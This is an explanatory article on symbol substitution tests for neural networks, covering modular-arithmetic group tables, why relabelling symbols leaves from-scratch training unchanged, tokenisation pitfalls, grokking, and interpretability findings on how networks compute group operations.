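# Testing whether neural networks learn relations between symbols that have no grounded meaning

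## What a symbol substitution test is

A symbol substitution test is an experiment in which researchers replace the familiar symbols of a text with arbitrary ones and check whether a neural network still gets the relations between them right. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in small steps until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained this way on enormous amounts of ordinary text. A model that completes "3 + 4 =" with "7" may therefore be adding, or it may be repeating a string that appeared many times in its training. Researchers write the same sum in made-up symbols so that the model has no familiar string to repeat.

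Researchers have used this idea in different kinds of experiments to answer different questions. A small arithmetic example shows how the experiments differ.

### A clock with five hours

On a clock whose hours run from 0 to 4, adding means moving the hand forward, and after 4 the hand returns to 0. So 1 + 2 = 3 as usual, but 3 + 4 = 2, because moving four hours forward from 3 takes the hand past 0 to 2. There are 25 such sums, one for each ordered pair of hours, and together they fully define addition on this clock.

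Now suppose we replace the five numbers with five letters and the plus sign with a small circle, and list the letters alphabetically so that their order reveals nothing about the numbers. B ∘ H is the entry where the row for B meets the column for H.

| ∘ | B | H | K | Q | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | H | T | B | K | Q |
| **H** | T | Q | H | B | K |
| **K** | B | H | K | Q | T |
| **Q** | K | B | Q | T | H |
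| **T** | Q | K | T | H | B |

One of the five letters plays the part of zero. It is worth looking for it before reading on.

K stands for zero. Adding zero changes nothing, so the row for zero must repeat the letters along the top, and only K's row does. A reader can work this out without knowing which number K replaced. The rest of the clock can be recovered in much the same way, because repeatedly adding T, starting from K, gives the order K, T, B, Q, H before returning to K.

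The change from numbers to letters followed a fixed table, in which 0 became K, 1 became T, 2 became B, 3 became Q and 4 became H. Replacing symbols according to such a table is called substitution. This substitution is one-to-one, or bijective, meaning that different symbols always get different replacements, so anyone who has the table can undo it. If 1 and 3 had both become T, then 1 + 1 = 2 would have become T ∘ T = B, 1 + 3 = 4 would have become T ∘ T = H, and 3 + 3 = 1 would have become T ∘ T = T. T ∘ T would then have three answers, and no learner could get it right every time.

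Mathematicians call a structure like this clock a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the same set. The operation must meet three conditions. It must be associative, which means that moving the brackets doesn't change the result, so (B ∘ Q) ∘ H and B ∘ (Q ∘ H) both equal H. The set must contain an identity element, here K, which leaves every member it combines with unchanged. Every member must also have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity, as Q does with B.

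The clock in numbers and the clock in letters are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same pattern of relations, so a renaming turns one into the other. Isomorphic systems can look different. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) point out in *Grokking* that multiplying the non-zero remainders modulo a prime number *p* is the same operation, up to renaming, as adding on a clock with *p* − 1 hours. When *p* = 5, the remainders are 1 to 4, and each product is replaced by its remainder after division by 5, so 2 × 4 = 3. Renaming 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 4 as 2, and leaving 3 unchanged, turns this into addition on a four-hour clock. A network that gets only arbitrary symbols cannot distinguish the two operations.

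### How a network learns the table

Machine-learning papers usually call a symbol a token, meaning one unit of a model's input or output. The designer chooses what counts as one unit. Large language models mostly use words and pieces of words. *Tabula nearly rasa* (Hahn and Baroni, 2019) used single characters, which gave its English model a vocabulary of just 60 symbols. Power and colleagues, who worked with clocks of up to 97 hours, gave each hour its own symbol. The network therefore received 43 as one symbol, without the hint about its size that a 4 followed by a 3 would have given.

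The network looks up a list of numbers for Q, called its embedding, and uses that list rather than the letter's shape in all its later calculations. Embeddings usually start out random, but training adjusts them along with the other weights, and they can come to hold a good deal of information. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that the embedding of "Queen" can already encode *female*, and that of "108" can already encode *divisible by two*. A network trained on the clock could likewise store each letter's place on the clock face in that letter's embedding.

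The usual training task is to predict the next symbol. Given "Q ∘ H =", the network returns a probability for every symbol in its vocabulary (the five letters, the circle and the equals sign). Before training, each symbol gets a probability of roughly 1/7. If the network gives the correct symbol, B, a probability of *p*, its penalty, or loss, is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The training algorithm calculates which direction to move each weight and each number in each embedding to reduce the loss, moves them all a tiny step, and goes on to the next example, without any information about addition, clocks or zero.

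A network with enough weights can memorise 25 answers, so a perfect score on the training sums proves little. Researchers therefore keep some sums, called held-out sums, out of training and use them only for testing. Suppose Q ∘ H is held out. A network that has only memorised the training sums has to guess, and its chance of being right is one in five if it has at least learned that answers are letters. But the pattern of the table determines the answer, because every row contains each letter exactly once and, with that cell blank, the row for Q lacks only B. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku. Order makes no difference on this clock, so the network could copy the answer from H ∘ Q = B if that sum stays in view. When Todd and colleagues want to rule out copying, they remove the sum in both orders.

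### Three questions

If the network fills in the held-out cells correctly, this shows only that it has learned the relations between these five letters well enough to extend them to cases outside its training.

A symbol substitution test checks whether a network can apply what it has learned to other symbols. If someone rewrites the clock in V, W, X, Y and Z, no person or machine can work out V ∘ X without some clue about which letter does what. A fair test has to supply that clue, perhaps as a few solved sums in the new letters or a list matching them to the old ones. Otherwise it has to test a rule that doesn't depend on particular symbols, such as "answer yes if the two symbols are the same". A network might fill in the whole table in B, H, K, Q and T and still fail every substitution test.

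K behaves as zero does, but whether it stands for zero depends on what philosophers call grounding, the connection between a symbol and something outside the system of symbols. Thought experiments such as the Chinese Room explore this question. A score on held-out sums alone cannot settle it, because the same 25 entries also describe the rotations of a regular pentagon. A network trained on them would get the same score whether its trainers had numbers or rotations in mind.

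### Four designs

The most direct design is to train a network from scratch on the scrambled alphabet, so that it starts from random numbers with no earlier exposure to language or arithmetic. This tests whether a network can learn from the relations within a body of text alone, without using what the symbols meant before. In the clock example, the network would be trained on some of the 25 letter sums and nothing else.

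Scrambling the symbols hardly matters to an untrained network. A short lemma in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) shows that if you shuffle the vocabulary, and shuffle the rows of the embedding table and output layer to match, the model assigns every renamed text the same probability as the original. Since the embeddings start as random numbers, "3" is initially as arbitrary as "Q". By that reasoning, Hahn and Baroni's character-level networks belong here too, although they were trained on unscrambled German, Italian and English. The networks started with no list of words, and the researchers had deleted the spaces from the text.

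Scrambling does make a difference when the original symbols have internal structure. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) replaces each word piece in the training text with its own random string of characters, which keeps the grammar but breaks any link between how a word looks and what it means. The substitution can also be partial. One experiment in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) replaces only the operation signs with arbitrary letters and keeps the numbers unchanged.

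A different approach is to train a network on some symbols and test it on others that never occurred in training. This tests whether the network has learned a rule about how symbols relate or only facts about the ones it saw. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) build such tests from templates, which are strings with placeholders. One template is a tiny program that sets α to 1 and β to −1 and then prints α. They fill the placeholders with one set of variable names for training and another for testing, always giving different placeholders different names. Their simplest task is to say whether two symbols are the same. The network might train on AA, BB, AB and BA, then be tested on CC and CD.

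The test is even harder when the answer is itself a new symbol. On the clock, a network might learn K ∘ B = B and K ∘ H = H and then be tested on K ∘ Z, where Z is new. The correct answer is Z, so the network has to produce a symbol that was never the correct answer during training, which is a separate difficulty from learning the rule.

Researchers can also change what the symbols mean in every sequence. For example, K may be zero in one training example and Q in the next, and only the sums within each example show which symbol is zero. Todd and colleagues do this with a collection of groups. For each sequence, they pick some groups, randomly assign the members one-to-one to a set of 16 symbols, and write out 200 facts. The symbols have no fixed meanings for embeddings to store, so the network must infer each symbol's role from the sequence, without any change to its weights. This is in-context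 learning, and the design tests whether a network can do it when the context is the only source of information about what the symbols mean.

*Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to ordinary text by drawing new random embeddings for every sequence. Such a model should assign the same probability to "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke", since a one-to-one renaming turns one into the other. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) changes the rules as well as the names. Each training sequence comes from a different randomly generated program that emits one symbol at a time.

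The remaining design takes a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large body of ordinary text, and replaces the symbols it knows to test how far its competence depends on them. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) give the model a table matching familiar symbols to new ones, then a sum written in the new notation. In their most misleading prompts, the replacements are words that form a question. With "what" for 3, "is" for 4, "France" for the plus sign and so on, the sum 34825 + 6071 becomes "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct response is 40896, or its equivalent in the new notation.

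*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) swaps part of the vocabulary one-to-one, so that "school" might become "apple" throughout, and gives the model some solved examples but no table of the swaps. A comparison version replaces each occurrence of "school" with a new random word, so the substitution can't be reversed. Any advantage on the reversible version roughly measures what the model has learned from the examples rather than recalled from training. *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) permutes the letters of whole languages. It gives the model disguised French under an invented name, along with a dictionary in the same disguise. Any answer in the disguised language can be converted back into French for marking.

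### Why a result in one design does not carry over to another

If a network has learned the letter table from scratch and we swap K and Q in the test questions, the true sum Q ∘ H = B becomes K ∘ H = B. The network will presumably answer H, which is right by the table it learned but wrong by the new one. Since it was given no sign of the swap, it would be odd to count this as a failure to learn addition on a clock.

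Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, make the general point that some tasks survive any one-to-one relabelling of their symbols, while others survive only certain ones. If the rule is to find the earlier occurrence of a symbol and repeat whatever followed it, the answer to "a b … a" is b and the answer to "u v … u" is v, and the same mechanism produces both. Other tasks depend on fixed relations between particular symbols, and a relabelling leaves them intact only if it preserves those relations (mathematicians call such a relabelling an automorphism). Deciding whether two symbols match is a task of the first kind and recalling a fixed clock table is one of the second, so success with new symbols on a matching task is weak evidence about what a network trained on the table would do.

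Networks trained on fixed meanings and networks trained on changing meanings can each fail where the other succeeds. A network trained on one fixed alphabet can store the clock in its embeddings, but may fail once K no longer means zero. A network trained on constantly changing assignments has to infer the clock from the solved sums it is given. Without any, it can only guess at K ∘ H, which the fixed-alphabet network could answer from its embeddings.

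Pretrained models are harder to interpret than either, because of what they have already learned. If one gets a sum in unfamiliar symbols wrong, it may be unable to handle the relations, the words' old associations may have interfered, or it may have misread one line of a long correspondence table. A correct answer is ambiguous too, because a model that has the table can translate the sum back into digits and add in the usual way, in which case the test has mostly measured translation. A network trained from scratch on the letters can't do this, because it never learned the digits.

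## Training from scratch on a scrambled alphabet

Over many runs, networks trained from scratch on the five-hour clock written in digits will get the same average score as networks of the same kind trained on the clock written in letters. We can know this without running the experiment, because it follows from how such networks start and how training changes them. The argument applies to any consistent one-to-one substitution, and we can also use it to identify which details of an experiment would make it fail.

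### Why the names make no difference

A network that predicts the next symbol has two tables with one row per symbol. The input table holds the embeddings, and the output table holds the numbers the network uses to calculate each symbol's score as a possible next symbol. The remaining weights work on lists of numbers and are not tied to any symbol.

Say the row for 3 in the input table is (0.2, −0.5). Now copy the network, but give that row to Q, and move every other row in both tables to the letter that replaces its digit. When the copy gets "Q ∘ H =", it looks up the same numbers as the original does for "3 + 4 =". It therefore does the same calculations and gives B exactly the probability that the original gives 2. Write θ for all the numbers in the original network, Pθ for the same numbers with the rows moved, and L for the loss. Then

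L(letters, Pθ) = L(digits, θ).

This is the lemma from *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* again, and it covers only a network whose weights stay put. During training, the weights follow the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each number in the network rose slightly. If raising the 0.2 in the row for 3 lowers the loss on the digit sums, raising the 0.2 in the copy's row for Q lowers the loss on the letter sums by the same amount. The gradient therefore moves with the rows. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient ∇L, so one step of training on the letters gives

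Pθ − η∇L(letters, Pθ) = P(θ − η∇L(digits, θ)).

The right-hand side is the original network after one step on the digits, with its rows moved. The copy therefore still differs from the original only in the order of its rows, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The update commutes with the permutation, meaning that moving the rows and then training gives the same result as training and then moving them.

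Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, keeps a running average of each number's past gradients and of their squares, and uses both to set the step size. Because it applies the same formula to each number separately, moving a row moves its averages with it.

So far the copy has started from the original's own numbers, but in practice the second researcher draws new random ones. If the software draws every row independently from the same distribution, every arrangement of the rows is equally likely, so Pθ is as likely a starting point as θ. Every possible run on the digits then has an equally likely counterpart on the letters, with the same scores throughout. The average accuracy, the spread and the share of runs that fail are therefore the same for digits and letters. Two particular runs may still differ, as two runs on the digits would.

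In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved a general theorem of this kind. It requires that some change to the weights can cancel the change to the data, that the update rule commutes with the two changes together, and that the random starting weights are just as likely after the change to the weights as before. They add that it also covers updates with a random element and rules that use the whole history of training, as Adam does. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also note that the symmetry holds under Adam and when training on small random batches.

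An earlier paper had already given the property a definition. Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, call a learning algorithm invariant under a relabelling if training it on renamed data and testing it on a renamed item gives the same score as using the originals. For algorithms with a random element, they ask only that the scores agree on average. (They were interested in letters missing from the training data, where the same symmetry can make a network fail.)

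The digit 7 never had its conventional meaning for a model trained from scratch. Whatever the model learns about 7 comes from the training text, and the scrambled text contains the same facts about the replacement symbol, so scrambling removes nothing. If the embeddings of the five hours end up in clock order, the model learned that order from the sums.

Starting without any such order makes learning harder. Early in training, a network can behave much like a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new case with the training cases on a fixed scale of similarity. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) use the symmetry to prove that no kernel method that treats all relabellings alike can do well at adding on a clock with *p* hours unless its training data include at least a constant fraction of all possible cases, however large *p* is. A network can escape this limit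 later, once its weights have moved far enough to change what counts as similar. With suitable bounds on the size of the weights, the fraction needed to predict the sum then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*p*^(1/3).

The symmetry has stronger consequences when renaming symbols leaves the training data as a whole unchanged. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) studies sequences in which the next symbol depends on the last few. Each sequence has its own randomly drawn rule, and the draw favours no symbol. The paper proves that if a simplified transformer (the type of network behind most language models) starts with weights that no renaming alters, such as all zeros, they stay that way throughout training. Any block of weights that compares two symbols can then contain only two values, one for "same" and one for "different". *Transformers Provably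 Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same argument to reduce training whole weight matrices to training eight numbers. This restriction doesn't apply to a network trained on the clock, because swapping K and Q changes the clock's table.

### When the names do matter

The proof applies only if each symbol has its own row. A designer may instead feed in the hour as a single number, so that hour 3 enters the network as the value 3. The inputs for 3 and 4 are then closer together than those for 0 and 4, which helps the network learn if neighbouring hours have similar answers and hinders it if they don't. Shuffling the hours changes which ones are neighbours, and the network has no separate rows that could be rearranged to undo the change.

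Some changes to quantities are still harmless. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) considers models that begin by multiplying the input by a matrix of trainable weights. If training finds the single best set of weights and puts no penalty on their size, the weights can cancel a linear change to the input. For example, if every hour value is doubled, halving a weight cancels the change. Exchanging 1 and 4 while leaving 2 and 3 alone is not linear, so this argument does not cover it.

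Fixed codes can cause a similar problem. Tupper and Shahriari compare two ways of writing a letter as 26 bits. In the localist code, each letter has a single 1 in a different position, so every pair of letters is equally different. In the distributed code, a letter can be any mixture of 0s and 1s. Some letters share more bits than others, so a substitution changes which letters overlap. No letter has a lasting advantage in their experiment because they draw new random codes for every repetition. But a fixed code such as ordinary binary would favour some substitutions over others.

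Pretrained embeddings violate the condition on the starting values. The row for 7 may already contain information about size or oddness, while the row for Q contains information about a letter. A network that starts with these rows has an advantage on sums written in digits, which it loses when the symbols are scrambled. If the researcher moved the pretrained rows along with the names, the network would start with the digits' embeddings under new labels, and the scramble would have no effect.

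Tokenisation, the step that cuts text into symbols, can break the correspondence without anyone noticing, because a substitution that is one-to-one on characters may not be one-to-one on the symbols that reach the network. Most language models cut text into tokens drawn from a fixed list of common character strings. Suppose a researcher replaces digits with letters in the raw text, so that 3, 1 and 4 become c, a and t. The number 314 becomes "cat", which may be a single token, while 431 becomes "tca", which probably isn't. If the tokeniser had split both numbers into single digits, they now have different lengths, and the embedding of "cat" has no connection with those of its letters.

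Scrambling the alphabet can make the task harder or easier by changing how the tokeniser splits the text. If a scramble breaks common words into single letters, the network has to reassemble them from longer sequences. Scrambling numbers might make the task easier if the tokeniser originally split them at awkward places. In either case, a change in accuracy would be weak evidence about whether the network relies on meaning.

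The researcher can fix this by tokenising first and then substituting whole tokens, which restores the exact symmetry, or by building a new token list from the scrambled text. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the list, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair, so on scrambled text it makes the same joins between the substituted characters. This works only if the tokeniser doesn't use alphabetical order to choose between equally frequent pairs and has no special rules for spaces, digits or capitals that the substitution would disturb.

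A substitution that gives two symbols the same replacement destroys information, as when 1 and 3 both became T on the clock. Giving one symbol two replacements preserves the information but makes the task harder. If a coin toss decides whether each 3 becomes Q or R, a reader with the table can still recover every sum, but the network has to learn 36 combinations instead of 25, and learn that Q and R behave alike. When the answer is 3, the network can't predict which letter the toss produced, so it will be right only half the time on those sums unless the scoring accepts both letters.

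### Arbitrary names for seven operators

Andy Gray's experiment in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* included a scrambled condition of the kind the proof covers. The experiment used the whole numbers from 0 to 63, which fit in six binary digits, and seven operators. Five compare two numbers bit by bit. AND gives 1 where both bits are 1, OR where at least one is, and XOR where exactly one is, while NAND and NOR reverse the results of AND and OR. The other two shift a number's bits one place left or right.

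Each problem has two hidden operators, applied in sequence. The network gets five numbers, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *u*, for which (*a* op₁ *b*) op₂ *c* = *d*, and has to work out both operators and apply them. For example, the numbers might be 13, 10, 18, 23 and 9. In binary, 13 is 001101 and 10 is 001010, so 13 XOR 10 is 000111, which is 7, and 7 OR 18 is 23. No other pair of the seven operators turns 13, 10 and 18 into 23. The network must name XOR and OR, write out the intermediate result, 7, and apply OR to 7 and the fifth number, 9, which gives 15.

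Seven operators make 49 ordered pairs. Gray held out one pair and trained a small transformer, with about 180,000 weights, on about 3,000 examples of each of the other 48. The training data still included every operator in both positions. Gray repeated this with each of the 49 pairs held out in turn, and studied four of them more closely, with three runs in each of three conditions. The operators had their usual symbols in one condition and arbitrary letters in the "opaque" condition. In the "label-only" condition, the network named the operators without writing out any calculations. The table gives the average percentage correct on the held-out pair, with the spread between runs.

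| Held-out pair | Usual symbols | Arbitrary letters | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2 ± 2.0 | 73.0 ± 5.1 | 29.1 ± 0.8 |
| AND, then left shift | 55.3 ± 3.9 | 65.9 ± 1.9 | 14.5 ± 2.5 |
| Right shift, then XOR | 28.2 ± 6.6 | 24.6 ± 7.0 | 6.1 ± 3.2 |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4 ± 17.7 | 56.3 ± 14.2 | 33.3 ± 9.8 |

The network learned all its embeddings from scratch, so the symbols had no meaning for it before training. The first two columns therefore come from the same experiment with different random numbers, and could differ only by chance or through a programming error. Their similarity does not support Gray's conclusion that generalisation "does not depend on pre-existing symbol meaning".

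The gap of almost 11 points for AND followed by left shift could be due to chance, even though all three runs with letters beat all three with the usual symbols. If names make no difference, one pair in ten should split this cleanly in one direction or the other, so the chance of at least one such split among four pairs is about a third. The comparison is still a useful measure of how much results vary between runs.

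The numbers were also effectively scrambled in both conditions. Each integer entered the transformer as a single token, so 12 and 13 started with unrelated embeddings, and nothing in the input showed that 13 is 001101 in binary. The network had to learn from the chains how 64 arbitrary symbols combine.

The better evidence for rule learning is the score on the held-out pairs, which averaged 41.8% over all 49. Guessing both operators at random would be right about 2% of the time. Gray also tested simpler methods that predict from similar training examples. The best of them, kernel ridge regression, averaged 4.3%, and two others scored zero on every pair. This comparison is limited because those methods worked from the raw numbers, whose sizes are a poor guide to their bits. Also, a nearest-neighbour method that copies a whole answer from training could never name the missing pair.

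Another of Gray's baselines estimates a table for each operator from the training chains, then tries every pair of operators until one fits. It scored at least 99.2% on the seven pairs for which Gray lists results, so the training data contained nearly everything needed. The transformer scored 88 to 94% on chains of the kinds it had trained on, but its averages on the held-out pairs ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%. The transformer did worst when the two operators were closely related, such as OR and AND. Gray suggests that right shift is difficult because it discards a bit, which lets the network fit the training chains with an approximation that fails on the new pair.

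A further test checked whether the network based its answers on the right inputs. Gray calls it a causal substitution test, although it replaces numbers in the problem, not the symbols' names. In the example above, changing 23 to 21 leaves the first operator unchanged but makes XOR the only possible second operator, since 7 XOR 18 is 21. Starting from 200 unambiguous problems with XOR followed by OR, Gray made changes like this for each of the seven operators. The network named the new operator in 77 to 100% of cases. When the change affected the first operator, the network still named the original second operator in 94 to 100% of cases. Separately, replacing *u*, which carries no information about either operator, changed the operators the network named in at most 3% of cases.

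A network that had only memorised common answers would not respond so selectively. But most of the altered problems use pairs that were in the training data, so the test mainly shows which numbers the network uses to identify each operator. Only the held-out score measures how well it handles new combinations. The label-only column suggests that writing out the calculations helps a great deal with these.

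### A rule with one case missing

Gray's other experiment uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all change together according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. Gray hid the outcome of one of the eight possible three-cell patterns throughout training. Similar patterns are no help, because changing any one cell reverses the outcome. The network did get an indirect clue, because it predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as input for the next, so a mistake on the hidden pattern could cause visible mistakes later.

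After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded on the hidden pattern, which Gray defines as at least 70% accuracy. After 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded, although Gray didn't repeat the two patterns that had already shown partial success. On a more complicated rule with 8 of 32 patterns hidden, all ten runs succeeded, but none did when the network predicted only one step.

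This network receives the cells as quantities, and a prediction such as 0.7 goes back in as 0.7, so the relabelling proof doesn't strictly apply. Even so, the results for Rule 150 look roughly as we would expect from the symmetry. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere leaves the rule true and exchanges each pattern with its opposite, such as 000 with 111. After the longer training, 3 of 10 runs succeeded for 000 and 4 for 111, while all ten succeeded for 001, 110, 011 and 100. Gray also tested Rule 30, which the swap doesn't preserve, and found that all ten runs succeeded for one pattern and none for its opposite.

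## What networks learn from group tables in arbitrary symbols

Addition on a clock is one of the few tasks for which researchers can explain in detail how a trained network gets its answers. In most experiments on group tables, each symbol keeps one meaning throughout training, and the researchers hold out some of the table's cells.

### Memorising first, generalising later

Power and colleagues trained small transformers on a random share of the cells in various tables. In their best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97 and the network trained on half the cells. It got almost all of those cells right within 1,000 training steps. On the held-out cells, it did little better than guessing for the first 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. They called this late jump "grokking".

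The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. One of their tables was for S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. When the network trained on 25 to 30% of the cells, removing another 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With much more data, the scores on training and held-out cells rose roughly together. With weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the network needed less than half as much data as with most of the other adjustments they tried.

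Networks never generalised from some tables. With the formula *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they only memorised, even when they trained on 95% of the cells. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison between random tables and scrambled clock addition. They filled 97-by-97 tables at random, except that each symbol appeared exactly once in every row and column, as it does in a group table. All 24 networks trained on these tables memorised their training cells but got fewer than 0.14% of the held-out cells right, compared with about 1% for guessing. (A network can do worse than guessing because any symbol that already appears in the same row or column is certain to be wrong.) Another 30 networks trained on scrambled versions of clock addition had a median held-out accuracy of 100%. Gu and colleagues scrambled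 these more thoroughly than an ordinary substitution would, by using a different substitution for the left inputs, the right inputs and the answers.

### How a network adds on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a network adds by examining its weights (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums on a 113-hour clock. The calculation they found is easier to follow on a seven-hour clock, where 3 + 6 = 2.

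If the seven symbols are spaced evenly around a circle, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. Symbol 3 is then at 154.3° and symbol 6 at 308.6°. The two angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of symbol 2.

The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add the angles. It uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

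sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 3 and 6, the first gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22 and the second gives 0.97, which are the cosine and sine of 102.9°. The last layer compares this position with that of every possible answer *c* by calculating cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct.

The network does this on several circles at once. On circle *k*, it multiplies every symbol's angle by *k*, so larger values of *k* take the symbols around the circle in bigger steps. The score for an answer *c* on a clock with *p* hours is the sum over the circles of

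cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

For 3 + 6 on the seven-hour clock, three circles give these scores.

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| *k* = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

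Every circle gives the correct hour its highest score, but the scores for the other hours vary from circle to circle. This variation matters more on a large clock. With 113 hours and only the first circle, the hour next to the correct one would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct hour's score of 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct hour scores 5 and the hour next to it scores about −2.

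A sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of them raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The network's performance therefore came from the five cosines, and the rest of the scores was mostly noise.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the circles during training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training sums without using the circles. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually switched to using the circles for those sums, although the loss on held-out sums hardly changed. Then the weights that stored the memorised answers shrank away, and the held-out loss suddenly dropped. They think weight decay favours the circles because the circles do the same job with smaller weights. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or some other restraint on the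 weights. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, so weight decay can't be the only possible cause.

### Where the circular order comes from

Power and colleagues had already noticed that the output weights sometimes formed a circle after training on clock addition. The network starts with random weights, so the circular order must come from the sums it was trained on.

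The sums do not determine a unique order, though. On the seven-hour clock, the circle with *k* = 2 puts the symbols in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. This order fits the sums as well as the usual one, because doubling every hour keeps all true sums true. In the letter clock with five hours, repeatedly adding T gave the order K, T, B, Q, H. Repeatedly adding B gives K, B, H, T, Q, and the table provides no reason to choose T over B as the symbol for 1. So a network can recover the circle and identify zero, but not which symbol was originally 1.

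Which circles a network uses depends partly on chance. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which value of *k* comes to dominate a neuron (a unit that adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the total) depends on how large and how well aligned that value's components were at the start. The number of circles also depends on the architecture. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), simple networks with one hidden layer used about half as many circles as the clock has hours, and one-layer transformers used far fewer.

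Multiplication shows even more clearly that the order comes from the operation. Networks learn multiplication modulo a prime, but researchers who looked for circles in the usual numerical order found a mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the pattern becomes simple when the numbers are ordered by repeated multiplication. For example, starting at 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 modulo 7 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. In this order, 3 is one step from the start and 6 is three steps, so their product should be four steps from the start, at 4, which is correct because 18 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7.

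### Matrices or cosets?

Circles aren't enough for S₅ because the order of two rearrangements can change the result, unlike the order of two rotations of a circle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks use a generalisation of the circles called a representation. A representation assigns a matrix, or square grid of numbers, to each member of a group, so that multiplying the matrices for two members gives the matrix for their combination. For a clock, these can be the matrices that rotate a circle. A representation is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones, and every finite group has a limited list of irreducible representations.

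In their account, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b* and multiplies them. It then scores each possible answer *c* by multiplying the result by the matrix for the inverse of *c* and summing the diagonal entries. This sum reaches its maximum when *c* is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix. In a network trained on S₅, the diagonal sums from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Different training runs often learned different representations.

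Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is the single number 1 or −1. They proposed a different mechanism. Each element of S₅ can be thought of as a shuffle of five cards. When shuffle *b* is followed by shuffle *a*, the card that starts in position 1 ends up in position 5 if *b* moves it to the position from which *a* moves a card to position 5.

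A single neuron can check this by adding two numbers, one for each shuffle. The number for *b* depends only on where *b* sends the first card, and the five possibilities might get 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The number for *a* depends only on which position *a* moves to position 5, and uses the same values with opposite signs. The two numbers cancel exactly when the card ends in position 5. If the total is positive, the neuron switches on and lowers the score of every answer that puts the first card in position 5. The neuron outputs zero for negative totals, so a second neuron with the signs reversed handles those. Twenty-five such checks, one for each combination of starting and final position, are enough to identify any shuffle.

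The shuffles that leave the first card in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Combining each of them with the same further shuffle gives a coset, such as all the shuffles that send the first card to a particular position. In more than 99% of the neurons in 228 networks, Stander and colleagues found that grouping the shuffles into cosets of some subgroup made the neuron's values more uniform, and usually almost constant. They also changed the neurons, without retraining, so that a negative total counted as if it were positive. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell by a factor of several million. The coset account predicts an improvement because one neuron can then replace two.

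Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both descriptions of the neurons were right. The five card positions can be represented as five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Every shuffle rearranges these points, and the four-by-four matrices that do so form one of the irreducible representations of S₅. A neuron computes how far along a fixed direction a shuffle sends one particular point. This value is a combination of the matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had said. It is also the same for all shuffles that send the point to the same place, so it is constant on cosets.

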